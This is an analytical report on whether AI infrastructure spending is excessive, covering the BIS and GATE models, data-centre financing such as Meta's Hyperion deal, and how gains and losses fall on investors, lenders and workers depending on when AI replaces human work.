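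The model also depends on winners keeping their positions. Frontier models lose revenue share quickly on OpenRouter, which is some evidence that a lead in AI does not last. If the companies wrongly expect lasting dominance, they are racing for a smaller prize than they think, and the overbuilding could be worse than the model estimates. The race should slow if they realize this.

Firms in the model gain a head start by committing before they know how productive AI will be. This weakens the case for waiting, which depended on rivals not taking customers in the meantime. BIS adds that shortages of chips and electricity may increase overbuilding, because firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity.

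The high chip rents of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence against overbuilding than they appear. They show that the industry did not have too much capacity this year, but the orders that worry the BIS are for capacity that will open in 2028 or later.

### What ends the boom

In the BIS model, the boom lasts only if AI turns out to be very productive. A bust begins when revenue falls short of expectations. It is deeper after a larger boom, and debt and forced sales of specialised equipment deepen it further.

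The annual report compares two cases. In "AI delivers", the firms earn their full expected revenue. In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50 percent lower and some financing partnerships between companies break up. For each case, BIS calculates the sector's surplus, defined as revenue minus capex and debt service. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes capex up, and it could become negative in "AI disappoints".

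BIS's chart covers total AI capex of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion for 2025 to 2030. Spending may exceed that range before the end of 2030. The four largest buyers will have spent about $1.15 trillion by the end of 2026, and Fitzgerald expects them to spend another $1 trillion in 2027. If they then kept spending $1 trillion a year, their total would pass $5 trillion by 2030, though some of that would not be for AI.

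### Why the two models disagree

The models differ first on whether spending makes AI better sooner. In GATE, it does so by design. In BIS's bad case, productivity falls by half however much the firms have spent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, another model of competing developers, is closer to GATE, since more resources per firm always bring the expected date forward. But in that model, unlike in GATE, firms that put more into speed have less left for safety.

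Experience lies somewhere between the two. Tadepalli suspects that more computing for experiments explains part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. But Amodei expects diminishing returns from extra research spending, and part of the rise in capex has only paid for higher prices. Spending probably brings the date forward, but by less than the growth in budgets suggests.

The models also include different benefits. GATE's planner counts everything people gain. The surplus in the BIS annual report includes only what the sector earns, although the working paper's efficient level refers to the technology's social returns. At a capture share of 20 percent, customers keep four dollars of benefit for every dollar of revenue, so a boom could lose money for investors and still benefit the economy.

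A firm's incentive to build comes from the part of the benefit it captures plus the revenue it takes from rivals. The figures below are invented to show what an extra $1 billion of spending could do.

| Benefit to everyone, $ billion | Seller's 20 percent | Revenue taken from rivals | Firm's return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | The firm does not build, and society loses a good project |
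| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.25 | The firm builds, and society gains |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | The firm builds, and society loses |

A race can therefore correct the underinvestment that Potlogea and Ho describe, or push firms into projects that are not worth their cost. The outcome depends mostly on the benefit to everyone, which depends on when AI replaces work and what the replaced workers do next.

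Rungcharoenkitkul's *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026) raises another objection to GATE's loop, one that does not depend on a race. Workers spend much of their pay on goods and services. If automation moves that income into further AI investment, the consumer market shrinks, and firms may stop automating because they expect too few buyers. In BIS's simulation of this case, growth rises at first and later falls below its historical rate of 2 percent a year. GATE cannot produce this because it has a single representative household, which receives the income whether it comes from work or from owning machines.

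### What each model implies for a near and a distant date

The BIS model does not include a date for AI's arrival, but a late arrival can do the same damage as disappointing productivity. In the earlier campus example, waiting five years or more instead of two cuts the present value of the chips' earnings by 52 percent, close to the 50 percent drop in BIS's bad case. AI could meet every technical expectation and still cause a bust if customers started paying for it a few years later than expected.

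The table gives the answer that each model implies for today's spending. These are inferences from the models' assumptions.

| Model | Replacement in about two years | Replacement in about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Far too little, although there is little time to build more | Too little, if more computing would bring the date closer |
| BIS | Too much, but revenue probably covers the cost | Too much, and revenue disappoints while the chips are still in use |

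If AI will replace human work soon, the disagreement matters little in practice. Data center campuses and grid connections take so long to build that even a planner with $25 trillion could do little to bring forward a date two years away. The companies would sell what they had built, and the overbuilding in the BIS model would mainly mean lower profits.

If AI will not replace human work for a long time, the economic models imply opposite policies, and the right one depends on the reason for the delay. If replacement is ten years away because AI needs far more computing and better algorithms, GATE supports spending more now. If AI models are nearly ready but firms need ten years to reorganise, more spending on AI would hardly move the date, and the BIS warning applies in full. Patel's February argument that AI models lack an essential ability fits the first explanation, and Amodei's account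 of slow approvals fits the second.

Whether the industry is building too much or too little also depends on what it spends the money on. Research may bring forward the date when AI replaces human work, while capacity for customers earns money only once they want it. Few companies disclose the split, but Anthropic's accounts show that serving customers took only about a quarter of its spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest presumably went on research and training. In GATE, that spending helps to bring replacement closer, but in the BIS model much of it goes on keeping up with OpenAI and Google, which are paying for similar research.

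## Who gains and loses if replacement comes early or late

If AI replaces paid work later than buyers expect, whoever paid for the chips and buildings bears the loss. Until recently, that was usually the company using them. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will exceed $800 billion in 2026. For the first time, that is more than their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, so other investors have to supply part of the money and take on part of the risk.

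### How the hyperscalers use other people's money

The simplest financing method is a lease, in which a developer builds a data centre and borrows against the rent that a hyperscaler has promised to pay. In a joint venture, the hyperscaler and an investment firm own the site together. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for one project, so its lenders have no claim on the parent companies' other assets. Many of the loans are private credit, which comes from investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market.

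In August 2025 Morgan Stanley expected outside investors to supply a little over half of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers' new computing would cost from 2025 to 2028, including about $200 billion through corporate bonds. The Bank of England now expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 alone, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

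Promises to pay later are larger still. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of them at seven companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). More than $1 trillion is for leases that have not begun, and the rest is guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. None of this counts as debt on the companies' balance sheets. The debt that does count should pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

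The Fed cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the $3 trillion is a total of future payments, not discounted to present value. Assuming the companies pay it evenly over 15 years, it would be worth about $1.9 trillion today at a 6 percent discount rate, still more than twice their recorded debt.

### Who owns what at Hyperion

Hyperion is a two-gigawatt campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta began construction in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then sold $27.3 billion of bonds maturing in 2049, so debt funds about 90 percent of the project.

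That money probably covers only the site. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for typical costs, buildings and power for two gigawatts cost about $27 billion, and the computing equipment about $58 billion more.

Van Nieuwerburgh describes the contract, under which Meta will be the only tenant from 2029 to 2049 through five consecutive four-year leases. A four-year lease roughly matches the life of a set of chips, and Meta can give up all or part of the campus at each renewal. The venture then has to sell whatever Meta gives up, and if the sale brings in less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. The minimum in this residual value guarantee is high enough to repay the bonds. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*, the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, which include all four renewal dates.

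The table shows what leaving might cost Meta. It assumes that the venture repays the bonds in equal yearly instalments from 2029, that the guaranteed minimum equals the remaining debt, and that the campus would sell for only $10 billion.

| Meta leaves in | Debt still owed, $ billion | Meta pays, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| 2037 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| 2041 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| 2045 | 8.5 | 0 |

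If replacement comes late and Meta leaves in 2033, Blue Owl loses its stake because the campus sells for less than the debt. Meta pays most of the remaining debt. The bondholders lose money only if Meta cannot pay, but that is most likely when AI has fallen short of expectations and the campus is hard to sell.

So Meta keeps most of the risk, but little of it appears in its accounts. American accounting rules let it leave out the later leases because it may not renew them, and the guarantee because it may not have to pay it, even though it is certain to either renew or pay. The arrangement costs Meta more than $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the bonds, which pay 6.58 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this is cheap for Meta, because investors value a software company with little debt more highly than an infrastructure company.

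The first buyers of Hyperion's bonds gained when the price rose from 100 to 110 soon after the sale, according to the slides for Van Nieuwerburgh's March talk, *Data Centers* (2026). PIMCO, which had doubted that labour savings alone could pay for AI, bought nearly $18 billion of the issue and made about $2 billion. The bonds depend mostly on Meta's ability to pay, so investors can buy them without believing that replacement will come early.

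### When the debt outlasts the chips

Many smaller borrowers have no company like Meta backing them, and their lenders rely on the chips as security. Specialist computing firms have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*.

Such a lender's safety depends on how fast the borrower repays. The resale price of an A100 fell 84 percent in about six years, or roughly 26 percent a year. The table applies that rate to a $100 chip bought with an $80 loan that the owner repays in equal yearly parts.

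| End of year | Resale price | Resale price in a slump that halves it | Owed on a five-year loan | Owed on an eight-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 37 | 64 | 70 |
| 2 | 54 | 27 | 48 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| 4 | 29 | 15 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 30 |

In normal times, the five-year lender can always recover its money by selling the chip, but the eight-year lender cannot do so from the second year on. In a slump, both lose money if the borrower fails in the first four years.

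PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) describes this mismatch as widespread, with chips losing value faster than their leases run. It also says the risk of many loans coming due at once has fallen, because long bonds like Hyperion's have replaced some short loans.

Chip suppliers have taken on some of the lenders' risk. In a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025, Nvidia agreed that until early 2032 it would buy any capacity the cloud company CoreWeave fails to sell. That makes CoreWeave a safer borrower and helps it buy more Nvidia chips. But if replacement comes late, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and have to pay for idle ones in the same years.

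The halved prices in the table are plausible. In 1992 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the standard explanation for such falls. The firms that would pay most for a specialised asset are in the same industry as its owner. When the whole industry is in trouble, those firms are short of money too, and the asset sells cheaply to an outsider who has less use for it.

AI data centres fit this description well. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many are custom-built and costly to convert. Hyperscalers that need less computing may also leave rented sites before closing the ones they own. Some investors argue that "compute is compute" and that plenty of other firms would take over an empty site. That is probably true if one tenant fails while demand is strong, but probably not if the tenant leaves because AI is not replacing work on schedule, since the other candidates would have the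 same problem.

### The Bank of England's warning

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it, which makes it hard to tell how much demand would exist without the supplier's money.

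If replacement comes late, many people who have never bought an AI share could lose money. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier layers of data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities. Funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios, according to the BIS. Some of these funds have already had to sell assets because investors wanted their money back.

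If replacement comes late, losses could spread through these links. A tenant might give up a site, the developer miss payments to a credit fund, the fund's investors withdraw, and the fund sell loans it made to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the bank expects the hyperscalers' hidden commitments to return gradually to their balance sheets in such a case, weakening their credit ratings.

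The Bank of England found that recent swings in AI shares and bond yields had spread little between markets and that the British financial system had been resilient, and it did not predict a crisis. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate. A Bank of England official pointed out in December 2025 that AI companies, unlike many dotcom firms, had "positive cash flows", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. That argument has since weakened because the largest companies are now spending that cash and borrowing as well.

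### What railways and telecoms left behind

BIS groups the British railway mania of the 1840s with the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more money than the commercial returns could justify. Investment then fell, causing a recession.

British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The network roughly tripled in length over the same period, to about 6,000 miles, and passengers and manufacturers used it for generations.

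Telecoms investors did worse. Global Crossing built a worldwide fibre-optic network and listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002. A buyer later took a majority stake for $250 million. The cables still worked, and the companies that later put video and software online got cheap capacity that earlier investors had paid for.

The AI boom is bigger than its predecessors relative to the economy. American railway investment averaged 2.4 percent of GDP a year from 1865 to 1890, and telecoms investment averaged 0.8 percent from 1996 to 2003. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment in AI data centres to average 3.6 percent from 2025 to 2032. Today's investors have one advantage over those in the earlier booms. The hyperscalers' strong cash flow kept their borrowing down until this year, according to a Fed report summarised in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

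Later users would also benefit less from an AI bust than they did from earlier ones. Track and cable lasted for decades, but two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete in about five years. A bust would leave behind buildings, grid connections and a large stock of old chips.

Even so, the second owner could do well. If a buyer paid $4 billion for buildings and power that cost $13 billion, and filled them with $28 billion of new chips, it would have a $41 billion campus for $32 billion. It would also buy the chips closer to when customers need them.

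### Why an early date may not reward investors

Early replacement brings in customers before the chips wear out. It does not guarantee that those customers pay much.

In the campus example with a two-year wait, the owner gains $6 billion if it earns $18 billion a year after arrival. It breaks even at about $14.9 billion a year, so a 17 percent fall in earnings removes the gain. If AI could replace the workers on the day the campus opened, but competition held earnings to $9 billion a year, the owner would lose about $7 billion, which is worse than a three-year wait at full prices.

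Competition matters this much because customers compare an AI's price with the cheapest alternative. If only one company sells an AI that can do an accountant's work, the alternative is an accountant at $100,000 a year, but once five companies sell one, it is the cheapest rival AI. If a seller charges $20,000 a job and an open-weight model can do the same work for a fifth of that, as Ornn's cost comparison suggests it sometimes can, the seller may have to cut its price to about $4,000. The campus would then need 4.5 million replaced jobs, up from 900,000, to support its $18 billion of sales.

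Price competition would hurt AI developers before chip owners, because a customer that leaves Anthropic or OpenAI for a free open-weight model still needs a data centre to run it. If replacement comes within two years, computing will probably be scarce, because new sites take longer than that to build. Chip owners could then charge high rents while developers cut prices to keep customers. Chip owners would face the same pressure a few years later, when the capacity ordered during the shortage opens.

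The evidence for price competition is mixed. Price cuts slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, but many customers still pay extra for the best model. A developer with a clear lead could keep a good part of the gain from early replacement while its lead lasts.

Customer firms may not keep the saving either. If one accounting firm replaces half its staff, its profits rise. Once its competitors do the same, they will start to cut their fees, and the gain passes to the businesses whose accounts they prepare.

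### Whether lost wages would cut spending

People who lose their wages buy less. If AI replaced work quickly enough, companies could end up producing more for customers who have less to spend.

The BIS *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes a "demand bottleneck," in which firms stop automating because they expect too few buyers. In its model, workers spend most of their income, while owners of capital save more. As automation moves income from workers to owners, workers' share of income falls further than it would with a modest productivity gain, but less than in the BIS case where AI drives growth by itself.

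In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini described a faster and harsher version of the story in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, AI improves as its developers hope. Firms dismiss office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI, the dismissed workers cut their spending, and firms whose sales are falling dismiss more people. Unemployment passes 10 percent and share prices fall by more than a third. Loans to software companies go bad, and so do the mortgages of people who used to be well paid. Citrini presented this as a scenario and did not claim it was likely.

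The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days. It pointed out that surveys showed steady adoption of AI and that job advertisements for software engineers were rising. It also argued that mass automation would need so much computing that its price would rise until people were cheaper for many tasks. In its view, a lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all workers while governments did nothing and little of the profit was reinvested.

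The basic arithmetic of the dispute is short:

> lost spending = wages lost × (share of income workers spend - share owners spend)

Suppose AI replaces a tenth of the world's $50 trillion of wages, workers spend 90 percent of their income, and owners spend 40 percent. These spending rates are invented, but it is well established that workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do.

| What happens to the $5 trillion | Lost spending, $ trillion | Share of world output |
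|---|---|---|
| It all goes to owners | 2.5 | 2.4 percent |
| Workers earn half of it back in new jobs | 1.25 | 1.2 percent |
| They do, and firms pass half of the remaining saving on in lower prices | 0.6 | 0.6 percent |

The last figure is close to the extra $550 billion or so that TrendForce expects the nine largest buyers to spend on AI infrastructure in 2027. Data-centre spending could fill a gap of that size while the boom lasts.

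The speed of the loss therefore matters more than its total size. Central banks and governments could offset a loss of 2.4 percent of output spread over ten years, or about a quarter of a percent a year. The same loss over two years would be enough to cause a recession in many countries. The worst-case loss also grows with the revenue AI sellers aim for. If sellers keep 20 percent of the saving, they would have to replace $12.5 trillion in wages a year to earn $2.5 trillion from replaced wages alone. If all of that $12.5 trillion went to owners, spending would fall by about 6 percent of world output.

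Events since February have mostly supported Citadel Securities' view. Business use of AI has grown steadily, the rent for computing has risen sharply, and job losses have not spread far beyond young workers in a few occupations. But its argument about computing costs is strongest in the short run, since a given piece of AI work gets much cheaper every year. Citrini's loop also assumes that nobody responds, whereas governments replaced a good deal of lost income within months during the pandemic.

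Rising share prices are also supporting spending for now. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms' share of the American stock market rose from 24 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025, and finds that this has encouraged households that own shares to spend more. A late date could reverse this. Consumers could therefore lose wages if replacement comes fast, or savings if it disappoints investors.

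### Taxes, regulation and local opposition

Governments would have a strong reason to take part of the gain from early replacement. The US federal government collects about $28,000 in income and payroll taxes, including the employer's share, on an unmarried worker who earns $100,000. If AI replaces that worker and the whole salary becomes company profit, the government collects $21,000 through the 21 percent corporate tax. It collects even less if the company uses the savings to lower prices, and it may also have to pay the worker benefits.

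A tax on AI services could make up the difference. If it took 10 percent of the campus's earnings after arrival, the gain in the two-year case would fall from $6 billion to under $3 billion. The owner might pass some of the tax on to customers, but that is hard in a market with several sellers.

Regulation could also delay revenue from AI. A rule requiring a licensed person to approve every contract or diagnosis would preserve hours of paid human work, however good the AI was. Such rules are more likely if replacement comes quickly, because it would anger many well-educated workers.

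Opposition to data centres has already begun. Van Nieuwerburgh lists complaints about noise, water and land, and says data centres are partly responsible for proposed electricity price rises in northern Virginia. If unemployment rose as well, more local governments would probably refuse new sites. That would hurt companies still looking for land and power, and help those that already have them.

### Early, middle and late arrival compared

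If replacement comes in about five years, the outcome depends mostly on who can still borrow. In the campus example, the first set of chips wears out just as replacement arrives, and the owner has lost $18 billion. If the owner can then raise $28 billion for a second set and earn $18 billion a year, it gains about $7 billion in today's money over the full ten years. If its lenders refuse, it has to sell the site, and the next owner gets that profit.

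The table assumes that companies carry out their present plans. E marks cells based at least partly on evidence, such as current prices, signed contracts or past booms. R marks cells based on reasoning, including the worked examples and economic models.

| | Early: about two years | Middle: about five years | Late: about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | High rents during the shortage, lower ones when new capacity opens (E) | Lose on today's chips, and gain only if they can finance the next set (R) | Lose on today's chips unless existing customers fill them (R) |
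| Building and power owners | Gain, because rivals cannot build in time (E) | Gain if the site suits newer chips (R) | Power keeps its value, while specialised buildings may sell cheaply (R) |
| Lenders | Data-centre loans are safe, but loans to software firms and dismissed workers may not be (R) | Depend on tenants renewing or guarantors paying (R) | Losses on loans against chips, with more protection where a company like Meta guarantees the value (E) |
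| AI labs | Fast growth, with rivals cutting into profit (E) | Survive if their cash and credit last (R) | Large fixed payments without the revenue to match (E) |
| Customer firms | Save wages until competition lowers their own prices (R) | The same, with more time to reorganise (R) | Cheap capacity after a bust, as with railways and fibre (E) |
| Workers | Many lose jobs at once, and new work may come slowly (R) | Fewer openings for beginners, more time for others to adjust (E) | Keep their jobs longer, but may lose savings or suffer in a recession (R) |
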